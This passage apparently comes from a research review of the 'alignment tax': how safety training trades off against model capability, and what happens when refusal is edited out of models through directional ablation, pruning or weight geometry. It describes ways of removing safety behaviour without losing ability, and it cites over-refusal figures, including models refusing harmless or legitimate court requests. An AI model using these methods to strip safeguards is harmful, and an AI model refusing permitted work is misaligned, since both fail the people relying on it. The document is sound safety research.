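An attacker can reverse the developer's trick by moving the state against *v* while staying at right angles to the ability direction. This removes *s* units of safety without reducing ability, and it takes a shift of length *s*/√(1 − *τ*). When the safety and ability directions are 60° apart, that is only 1.15 times *s*. At 10°, where the tax rate *τ* is 0.97, it is 5.8 times *s*.

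In Young's geometry, a value can be removed without reducing ability unless *τ* is exactly 1, meaning that safety lies entirely inside the ability subspace. Below 1, more overlap only means that this removal takes a longer shift. A long shift might still damage something else, so heavy overlap could deter an attacker in practice, but the theory leaves out such effects.

### Overlap that shrinks as models grow

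Some of the overlap between safety and ability may be an accident of storage. Models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, and so many directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Two unrelated features may end up slightly aligned for want of room. Young therefore splits the tax rate into two parts:

*τ = τ₀ + R(d)*

The first part, *τ₀*, reflects real connections between safety and an ability, and it doesn't change with model size. Young suggests that persuasion and manipulation may be connected in this way, because both require a writer to model the reader's beliefs and anticipate objections. The second part, *R(d)*, comes from crowding and depends on the number of dimensions, *d*. If unrelated abilities point in random directions, each adds about 1/*d* to the tax rate. A hundred of them would add 0.05 with 2,000 dimensions but only 0.005 with 20,000.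 However, *R(d)* doesn't shrink if the number of abilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

Young proposes distinguishing crowding from a real connection by measuring the tax for each task across a family of models of different sizes. If the tax shrinks toward zero as the models get larger, it came from crowding. If it levels off above zero, the connection is probably real.

The same check would improve a removal test. A random overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, so in a small model some abilities will depend on a value by chance. Researchers who found that removing a value reduced an ability could repeat the experiment on larger models from the same family. A loss that faded as the models grew would be poor evidence that the value was integrated, but one that persisted would be worth investigating. They would need to record whether each score rose or fell, because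 *τ₀* is also a sum of squares, which discards the signs.

### Where the theory may not apply

This assumes that the model encodes safety and ability as straight directions. Young notes that researchers have found such directions for simple concepts like refusal. A finer distinction, such as whether a chemistry question is homework or part of a plan to make a poison, may need many dimensions. A value encoded in a more complex way could affect an ability that seems to be at right angles to it.

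The theory is also local and describes only small shifts near the starting model. After a large shift, the directions may rotate. Such a rotation could explain why the invented model's score fell from 70 to 68 with safety training, then to 66 when researchers removed the commitment. Suppose safety and ability were 120° apart before training and 60° apart afterwards. Adding a unit of safety would lower ability by about half a unit, and removing it along the new direction would lower ability by another half. Advocates of integration hope for this sort of reorganization, but Young's formulas keep the directions fixed, so they can't represent it.

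Finally, *δ* is an average over many inputs, which suits benchmark scores. But values often matter most in rare situations, and an attacker picks the inputs on which a model is weakest. Young expects the alignment tax to be higher, and its geometry more complicated, for safety against attackers. The theory also takes *v* as given. If the direction researchers measure tracks apologetic phrasing more than concern about harm, their angles mostly measure how ability overlaps with apologetic phrasing.

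### Looking for safety in a model's weights

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested how far safety and ability overlap by looking for a set of directions that contained only safety. They studied five models from the Llama and Qwen families, mainly through their weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to get the change that alignment made, then used a standard decomposition to rank the directions of that change by importance. If the top directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should act through them more than harmless fine-tuning does.

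To test this, they trained aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the new learning that lay along the top directions. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the top quarter of directions preserved about 43 percent of the gain in math accuracy and 46 percent of the rise in harmfulness, while a random quarter preserved about 20 percent of each. The top directions were evidently useful for learning in general, harmful or not. In Llama 2 7B, their advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for math. The top quarter preserved 36 percent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 percent for a random quarter, but only about 40 percent of the math gain, compared with 30 percent.

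Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mix of four-fifths math data and one-fifth harmful examples. They then tried to filter out the harm by deleting whatever the models had learned along alignment's top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did math accuracy. Deleting the top directions hurt math more than deleting random ones did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster. When they compared the weight changes from different kinds of training, alignment and harmful training were never the pair that overlapped most, though they should share a safety subspace if one exists.

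These results make it less likely that researchers can remove a commitment by itself, because deleting the main alignment directions will probably delete general learning too. But they don't show that ability depends on safety. The overlap measures, like Young's tax rate, are built from squares, so they don't distinguish positive from negative overlap. The filtering also removed part of what the models learned later and left their original safety training in place.

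Researchers who try to pick out individual safety parameters may also get different results with different harmful questions. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran several methods for locating a model's "safety region", using ten different sets of harmful questions for each. They then divided the number of parts that all ten runs picked by the number that at least one run picked. Most of the results fell between 0.28 and 0.72. When they excluded parts that also mattered for ordinary requests, agreement dropped further, in one case from 0.62 to 0.16. Agreement among all ten runs is a demanding standard, but the drop suggests that the runs had agreed largely on parts that ordinary requests also use. The ability lost by removing a safety region could therefore depend on which harmful questions the researchers used to find it.

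### Neurons that safety and helpfulness share

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) gave an early explanation of the alignment tax, based on safety and ability sharing parts of the model. The researchers compared three models before and after safety training and ranked the neurons, the small units in each layer, by how much their activity had changed. They then ran the version of each model from before safety training while copying in the activity of the 20,000 top-ranked neurons from the safety-trained version. This recovered roughly 90 percent of the safety improvement, though those neurons were only 3 to 6 percent of the total. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

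Training for helpfulness changed many of the same neurons as training for safety, while training for reasoning changed a more distinct set. Chen and colleagues took the roughly 15,000 neurons that safety and helpfulness had in common and swapped their activity between the safe model and the helpful model. The safe model became more helpful but less safe, and the helpful model became safer but less helpful. This happened in all three model families, so safety and helpfulness required different activity in the same neurons.

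Disabling neurons that a safety value and an ability share can damage the ability even if the value contributes nothing to it. Similarly, two bakers who share an oven both have to stop baking if someone takes it away, even though neither was helping the other and they may have wanted different temperatures.

Competition between safety and math for the same neurons explains two results in *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In the first, setting the activity of safety-critical neurons to zero raised harmful responses by an average of 13.26 percent and lowered math accuracy by 18.19 percent. Silencing the same number of random neurons lowered math accuracy by only 7.32 percent. In the second, training models on math made harmful responses more common on average, by about 5 percent for the hardest of three problem sets. On a simple reading of the removal test, the first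 result means that the models' math ability depended on their safety, but in that case improving their math should not have made them less safe.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) also tried the opposite removal, disabling the components most important for reasoning. Accuracy on a reasoning task dropped to around 50 percent, near chance, while accuracy on a safety task stayed close to 100 percent. These figures come from simple classifiers reading the model's internal states, so they measure what information survived, not how the model would have behaved. Still, they suggest that recognizing a harmful request doesn't require much reasoning, though reasoning may depend on the components that handle safety.

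### Measuring the sign

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the angle between a safety direction and a reasoning direction in two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The safety direction runs from the model's average state after complying with 520 harmful requests to its average state after refusing them. The reasoning direction runs from incorrect solutions to correct ones. In the middle and later layers, the cosine between the two was consistently negative, with an average magnitude of about 0.13.

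That corresponds to an angle of roughly 97° and a tax rate of 0.017. If Young's formula applied, adding a unit of safety would reduce these models' reasoning by 0.13 units, and removing it would reverse the loss. The effect would be slight, and reasoning would certainly not depend on safety.

The estimate is shaky, though. The correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own, so the reasoning direction may partly reflect a difference in writing style. A negative cosine implies that training on reasoning should push a model away from safety. This happened in the 7B model, in all five layers that Zhu and colleagues had linked most closely to safety decisions. In the 3B model, the pushes went in both directions and nearly canceled out, even though the share of harmful requests it fulfilled doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The pattern of safety falling while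 reasoning held up did not appear in a 14B Qwen model or in small models from two other families.

There is a more basic problem with using such directions to predict how much removal will reduce ability. Young's *c* is the direction that improves an ability, but researchers usually measure a direction that represents something, such as whether a solution is correct. Pushing a model's state along that direction may not make the model any better at finding correct solutions.

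### Moral judgments that distort other judgments

For *Value Entanglement* (2026), Cho, Li and Leshinskaya wrote 68 sentences that varied independently in morality and grammar, and had people and models rate them for both. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water projects.

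Price estimates showed the same distortion. Cho and colleagues placed objects of known price in the background of good and bad deeds, then asked Qwen for each object's value. Its answers correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the deed and only 0.24 with the real price. When it rated the objects by themselves, the correlation with price was 0.78.

Cho and colleagues then located the model's direction for moral goodness and suppressed or reversed it in the internal states. The model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its valuations and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. But the correlation between its moral judgments and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. They also had the model rate the sizes of animals, to check that the intervention wasn't changing all of its ratings.

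In this model, the representations of moral and grammatical goodness overlapped positively. The grammar direction represents how grammatical a sentence seems to the model, not how accurately the model judges grammar. Pushing every virtuous sentence toward "grammatical" makes those judgments less accurate. Treating the grammar direction as Young's *c* would therefore wrongly suggest that removing morality makes the model worse at grammar.

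The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that removing an integrated value must make a model perform worse. Morality clearly influenced how Qwen handled grammar and prices, and the model did better without that influence. An improvement after removal therefore doesn't show that a value was imposed.

However, Cho and colleagues removed a representation of right and wrong without testing whether the model then acted differently. The overlap also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so safety training was not its only source. Three newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0, separated morality from grammar in their ratings about as much as people did.

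## What models lose and gain from safety training

Test scores are easier to measure than directions inside a model. Researchers can test a model, train it to be safer and test it again. The difference between the scores measures what the model lost or gained. Studies have found losses of 30 points, losses of less than one point and some gains. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers trained the models, so no single figure measures how much performance a model loses by acquiring a value.

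### Early results and the effect of size

OpenAI found an alignment tax while building InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 trained with RLHF scored lower than the original on standard tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, and on French-to-English translation.

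Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF greatly reduced the losses. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD v2 and translation. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the earlier model worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

InstructGPT is weak evidence about safety training, though. OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and allowed it to comply with harmful requests, so its alignment tax came mainly from turning GPT-3 into an assistant.

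In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to be harmless as well as helpful. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, so that the reward model would learn to score such replies lower. This training lowered the average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but raised it for the models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

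That gain appeared only when the models answered without seeing any examples. When the prompt included a few solved questions, the larger models scored about the same before and after training. Similarly, RLHF improved the larger models on a set of Python problems, but a 52-billion-parameter model without RLHF did slightly better when given a good prompt. The training seems to have helped the models work out what they were being asked to do, which a few examples can also do. If so, the gain probably didn't depend on the models' harmlessness.

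Larger models also handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and one trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at judging helpfulness. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

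The tax's apparent disappearance in larger models could be due to either their size or their familiarity with the training text. According to a footnote in the same paper, the crowdworkers' conversations were mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. The large models were therefore learning from text much like their own, while the small ones were learning from text they would not have written.

Later work makes size look less important. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports how supervised safety training affected three Qwen2.5 models on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The model with 0.5 billion parameters lost 5.4 points, the one with 3 billion lost 3.3 and the one with 7 billion lost 7.0. In one study, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters lost about 31 points, though its size was between the two at which Bai and colleagues had seen gains.

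### Safety training for reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models made in two stages, a simplified version of how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its model R1. In the first stage, reasoning training, developers train a chat model, here a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, on questions with long worked solutions. Huang and colleagues skipped this stage by downloading models that had already been through it, mainly s1.1-32B.

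The second stage is safety training. They ran each model through 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, five times over, and compared two datasets:

- **DirectRefusal** pairs every question with the same few words of reasoning and an immediate refusal.
- **SafeChain** pairs each question with a long chain of reasoning that ends in a safe answer. Other researchers had generated it with a larger DeepSeek model.

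They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). To measure safety, they asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and had an automated judge count the harmful answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
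| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The alignment tax relative to the reasoning model was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal took away more points than reasoning training had added, leaving the model worse at mathematics and science than the chat model it came from.

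Huang and colleagues describe safety training as a trade-off in which a model becomes safer but reasons less well. The s1.1-32B results fit that description, because the dataset that made the model safest also weakened its reasoning the most. The results for their other models fit less well. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Since the model became no safer, acquiring a value can't have caused the lower score.

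DirectRefusal might damage reasoning for reasons mostly unrelated to safety. It contains a thousand examples in which the model reasons briefly and then refuses to answer. A model trained on them could learn to reason less about everything. If it stops early on a competition problem, it will usually get the answer wrong, whatever its values. A good control would be a copy of the model trained on harmless questions with equally brief reasoning and short answers. If that copy also lost 30 points, the refusals would not be needed to explain the loss.

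A third model, DeepSeek32B, had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, and training it on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what a model would have written anyway. But SafeChain didn't make this model much safer, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent, so the loss could also have been small because the training changed the model little.

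### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They took safety datasets written by other models or people and asked the model they were about to train, s1.1-7B, to put each piece of reasoning and each answer in its own words. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the task, they kept the original. Then they trained one copy of the model on the original data and another on the rewritten data.

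The harmful questions and, with few exceptions, the decisions to refuse stayed the same. Besides DirectRefusal, the experiments also used STAR-1, whose reasoning applies written safety policies, and R1-ACT, which follows a fixed three-step check for harm. Before safety training, the model's reasoning score, an average over four tests, was 57.8. Its safety score, the average share of safe responses on three tests, was 38.3.

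| Dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Safety, original wording | Safety, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, the tax fell from 39.3 points to 9.1, so about three quarters of the loss came from how the examples were written. R1-ACT is even clearer evidence, because the average safety score didn't change while reasoning recovered by 21 points.

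After DirectRefusal training, the rewriting lowered the share of safe responses on a jailbreak test from 98.8 percent with the original wording to 91.2 percent with the model's own. With STAR-1, the rewriting recovered little of the loss in reasoning, and on one of the four reasoning tests it made the loss worse. At least 9 points of loss remained with every dataset, and nobody knows whether a better rewrite would recover them.

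Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of each kind of data. More examples in the original wording moved the model further from its starting point and hurt its reasoning more, while a larger share of rewritten examples did the opposite. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which they took as a sign that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, most of the effect of a thousand examples on the model's reasoning is probably incidental to teaching it to refuse.

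### Steering the updates away from ability

Other researchers keep the same data but change how training updates the model's weights. At each step, an algorithm calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve the model on the measure used in training. Researchers can calculate one gradient for safety and another for an ability, and check whether they conflict.

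*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with orthogonal gradient projection. The researchers calculate gradients for helpfulness and truthfulness from a couple of hundred examples each, then subtract the part of every safety update that lies along those directions. They tried it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they trained first to imitate safe responses and then on pairs of better and worse responses.

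| | Llama, IFEval | Llama, StrongReject | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 67.3 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary safety training | 43.3 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 95.5 |
| With projection | 57.7 | 94.5 | 64.0 | 97.1 |

Projection removed nearly all of Qwen's loss in following instructions and more than half of Llama's. Some losses persisted, including a 5-point drop in Qwen's score on AdvGLUE, a test of language understanding with deliberately confusing inputs. The researchers say that conflicting gradients are only one cause of the alignment tax. Others include poor data and badly tuned refusals.

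The method also protects only what its users think to measure. When the researchers protected helpfulness alone, Qwen still lost much of its accuracy on short factual questions, and when they protected truthfulness alone, it got worse at following instructions. The directions also rotated during training, which Young's formulas leave out because they treat directions as fixed. Directions measured only at the start failed to protect factual accuracy, but recalculating them every five steps protected it.

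Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, look for updates that ordinary tasks can't detect. Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, *W*. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of mathematics, code and common sense through the model and recorded the inputs that reached the layer, *K*. They then allowed only those safety updates, *Δ*, for which *ΔK* = 0. It follows that:

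*(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK*

The update leaves the layer's output on the recorded inputs unchanged. A harmful request produces different inputs, so the update can change the output there. In practice, ordinary tasks use almost every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues treat the directions those tasks barely use as unused.

Niu and colleagues presented this null-space method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. In Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the success rate of harmful requests in the HarmBench test from 13.8 to 0.5 percent, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics went from 81.7 to 82.0 percent. A competing method, W-DOOR, also cut the success rate to 0.5 percent, but the model's math accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. In Llama 3 8B, the null-space method's largest loss was about 3 points, on a test of following instructions.

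*SAVeR²* changes both the reward and the training updates. It replaces a single overall safety score with separate rewards for recognizing a harmful request in the model's reasoning, keeping harmful content out, reaching an answer that matches the reasoning, and offering useful advice when refusing. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but another language model judges them using written guidelines for each request. The same training includes mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. When a safety update would make the model worse at those tasks, the method removes the part of the update that would do so.

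The four models ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For the three smaller ones, the tax on an average of five tests was −1.5, 0.7 and −0.5 points. The largest lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test. Scores on some tests changed more than these averages. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, lost 6 points on one of its two programming tests. Because the models practiced mathematics and code during safety training, a tax near zero could combine a loss from the safety training with a gain from the practice.

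### Whether the loss was ever a cost of the value

If two methods make a model equally safe, and one costs 24 points while the other costs nothing, the 24 points weren't the price of being safe. More generally:

*cost of a value ≤ lowest tax of any method that instills it equally well*

The capability lost with the best method known at the time is only an upper limit on the alignment tax, because someone may find a method that loses less. By this reasoning, Huang and colleagues measured the losses caused by two training recipes. Refusing harmful requests may in itself reduce a reasoning model's mathematical ability very little.

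The phrase "equally well" is the weak point, because two models that refuse the same benchmark questions may have learned different things. Methods that preserve more of a model's abilities sometimes teach it less about safety. On WildChat, a safety test drawn from real conversations, Llama scored 59.4 after ordinary training but only 45.8 with gradient projection. When Niu and colleagues recorded more ordinary examples, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because fewer directions were left for the safety updates. The projection methods also started from chat models already trained to refuse most blatant requests, so the results cover only the abilities lost to some extra safety training, not to all of it.

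Refusing harmless requests has been a persistent cost of safety training. Before training with *SAVeR²*, a model refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Afterwards it refused 22.3 percent, and it would have refused 47.7 percent without training on harmless requests. Some of these refusals reflect bad judgment that better training could fix. But a model that can't tell whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a poisoner has to answer both or refuse both, and a cautious model will sometimes refuse the student. That part of the tax comes from acting on the value of avoiding harm.

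### Losses that accuracy scores miss

A model can also keep its score but get worse in other ways, such as calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a 70 percent probability of being right, about 70 percent of them are. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

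*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven Gemma and Qwen base models with the assistant versions their developers released. On a hard general knowledge test, accuracy changed by at most 3 points. Calibration error rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent, but their accuracy did not improve to match.

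Hu and colleagues repaired some of the damage by blending each base model with its trained version. In the simplest form, they set every weight as follows:

*blended weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × trained weight*

A *λ* of 0 gives the base model and a *λ* of 1 gives the trained one. Some blends were more accurate than either. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 percent on GPQA as a base model and 29.1 percent after training, but a blend with *λ* = 0.7 scored 33.0 percent and had about a fifth of the trained model's calibration error. For the two largest Gemma models, the best blend beat the trained version by more than 4 points on the general knowledge test.

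In removal experiments, researchers who only weaken a commitment can't assume that deleting it would have a similar but larger effect. Undoing 30 percent of Llama's training raised its GPQA score by 3.9 points, while undoing all of it raised the score by only 2.4. On another reasoning test, undoing 10 percent of the training made almost no difference, and undoing all of it lowered the score by 4.2 points. The blends also became more toxic as they approached the base model, so part of the safety training was being undone along with the rest.

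Training can also make a model's answers less varied, an effect Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022 with reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect by asking a model each of 200 factual questions ten times. The base version of Qwen3 14B gave ten answers with the same meaning to 1 percent of the questions, and the trained version did so for 28.5 percent.

The size of the effect depends on how a model is trained and how its answers are compared. In one family of models, the share of such questions was 0 percent in the base model, 1.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 4 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers. In another family that also went through both stages, it reached only 0.5 percent. In a larger test of 790 questions, the share was 40 percent when Liu compared the answers' spelling and 79 percent when he used another model to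 compare their meaning.

A common way to catch a model's mistakes is to ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. When all ten replies agree, this method does no better than a coin flip. The probabilities the model gave to individual words still carried a little information about which answers were wrong, so after training the model still had some uncertainty that its answers no longer showed.

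Both studies compared base models with finished assistants, so neither shows how much of the loss came from safety training. They do show that a test of accuracy alone can miss a large change in how a model answers. If honesty made a model better at recognizing which questions it can answer correctly, its calibration might improve while its accuracy stayed the same. A removal test that counted only right answers would then classify the honesty as imposed.

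### Why a tax of zero can count against integration

Developers want safety training that doesn't reduce a model's abilities, and the projection methods come close by keeping safety separate from ability. But a commitment that is separate from ability counts as imposed under the removal test. With the null-space method, this follows from the algebra. Adding *Δ* to the weights leaves the layer's output on ordinary inputs at *WK*, and so does subtracting it. If the method worked perfectly, the safety training wouldn't reduce the model's abilities, and anyone with a copy of the original weights could remove it without reducing them either.

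The better such a method works, the less useful it is to people who want values that nobody can remove without ruining the model. A developer might still reasonably prefer it, since a commitment can be reliable even if the model's other abilities don't depend on it.

The conflict isn't inevitable, because *SAVeR²* treats overlap differently from the other two methods. Suppose a model's weights can move along only two axes, horizontal and vertical, and moving up improves its mathematics. Two safety updates both move the weights 3 to the right, but one also moves them 1 down and the other 1 up.

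| Safety update | Orthogonal or null-space projection | *SAVeR²* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 down | 3 right | 3 right |
| 3 right, 1 up | 3 right | 3 right, 1 up |

Orthogonal projection and the null-space method remove all movement along the ability direction, even when it would help, while *SAVeR²* removes only movement that would do harm. A model trained with *SAVeR²* could therefore become better at mathematics because of its safety training, and exactly reversing that training would remove the improvement. This would satisfy both developers who want no alignment tax and advocates who want a model to lose ability when its safety training is removed. It may not happen in practice, because the improvement could come from the extra mathematics training and might remain after the model lost its commitment to safety.

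Scores from before and after safety training can't show whether a value is integrated or imposed, because they measure the effect of the training and not the effect of removing the value. A tax of zero might mean that the value has no connection to ability, or that it adds 2 points while clumsy training subtracts 2. A large tax is just as ambiguous. Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score from 63.4 to 32.5. Suppose researchers now removed the model's refusals. If its score returned to 63.4, the refusals had been lowering it. If the score stayed at 32.5, the training had damaged the model's reasoning independently of the refusals. If the score fell further, the model's remaining reasoning depended on its habit of refusing.

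## What happens to performance when refusal is edited out

Researchers can weaken a language model's refusals by editing its internals, without training it on anything new. Testing the edited model on ordinary tasks is the most direct form of the removal test. The results below are changes in score, so a minus sign means that the model did worse after the edit.

### Small losses on standard tests

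Early results suggested that refusal was almost separate from ability. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the safety of two Llama 2 chat models depended on about 3 percent of their parameters. Without those parameters, the smaller model complied with nearly all harmful requests, but its average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and common sense stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent for the intact model.

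However, Wei and colleagues had chosen those parameters to exclude the ones that ordinary tasks rely on. When they removed the parameters most important for safety without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35 percent. Random guessing would score about 37 percent, so the model had lost practically all its ability on these tests.

Only the less damaging removal counts toward the measured performance loss, and it left the model with most of its score. A researcher who had tried only the more damaging one would have concluded that almost everything the model could do depended on its refusals.

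Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, got a similar result with a different edit, in 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and resistance to popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are the changes, in points, for the largest model of each family:

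| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the changes were within the margin of error for all but two of the 13 models. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. If this overlap explains the drop, it is poor evidence that refusal is load-bearing, because removing a load-bearing commitment should hurt performance on tasks that don't call for it.

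The same pattern appeared in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on translating and summarizing rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Many of these rulings describe sexual and violent crimes in detail. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8 percent of these legitimate requests before refusal was edited out and none afterwards. Its MMLU score fell by 0.7 points and its HellaSwag score by 0.2, while its IFEval score rose by 0.5. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, from 71.5 to 64.4.

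Wuhrmann and colleagues conclude that the edit made the model somewhat less truthful. The edit could instead have left the model's knowledge intact and made it less likely to contradict popular beliefs. Scores for each category of question would help distinguish these explanations. A drop only on questions about conspiracies and stereotypes would suggest that the model had become less cautious on those subjects, while a drop on questions about nutrition would suggest a wider problem.

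The edit made the model better for the court's own work. It no longer refused any requests, and its translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models seem to lose more. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) edited refusal out of four reasoning models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. They tested each on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and hard reasoning puzzles (a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 percent of the original score. A drop of that size would take a model from 50 percent correct to between 35 and 47.5 percent.

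The error bars on these scores extend one standard error in each direction, so the true value lies outside them about a third of the time. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and for a model that attempts each once and solves 15, the standard error is about 9 points. A fall from 50 to 41 percent could therefore easily be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of the 12 would fall only about 2 percent of the time, though this figure is rough because scores from the same edited model are not independent.

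The decline is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal partly overlaps with general ability inside these models. There were also signs that the edit simply damaged them. On harmful requests, the share of reasoning that never finished rose in all four models, from a range of 0.3–2.4 percent to 2.4–4.1 percent. Some of it looped endlessly or turned into gibberish, especially in GPT-OSS 20B. That model failed to finish 40 percent of the time with another version of the edit, which the researchers did not use for the benchmarks.

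### An equally large edit somewhere else

An equally large edit in a direction unrelated to refusal controls for any damage caused by editing itself. The loss due to removing refusal is then the score after the unrelated edit minus the score after the refusal edit.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies a different behavior, illustrates this control well. In one half of the experiment, a model's answers went badly wrong in 21 of 50 cases. Removing the direction that the researchers had linked to this behavior reduced the number to 9, while removing a random one left it at 19. The random edit still changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers, so it affected the model but had little effect on the behavior. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on models' tendency to decline to answer. Random edits again produced no clear change, although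 the researchers ran that check only once.

Both of those controls concern behavior. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, applied the control to performance as well. They gave six models 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Model | Original | Refusal edit | Unrelated edit | Loss due to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.9 | −0.3 |
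| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | 72.6 | 74.8 | +2.2 |

With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Only the figure for Qwen3 32B suggests that knowledge may have depended on refusal, and one such figure among six is weak evidence.

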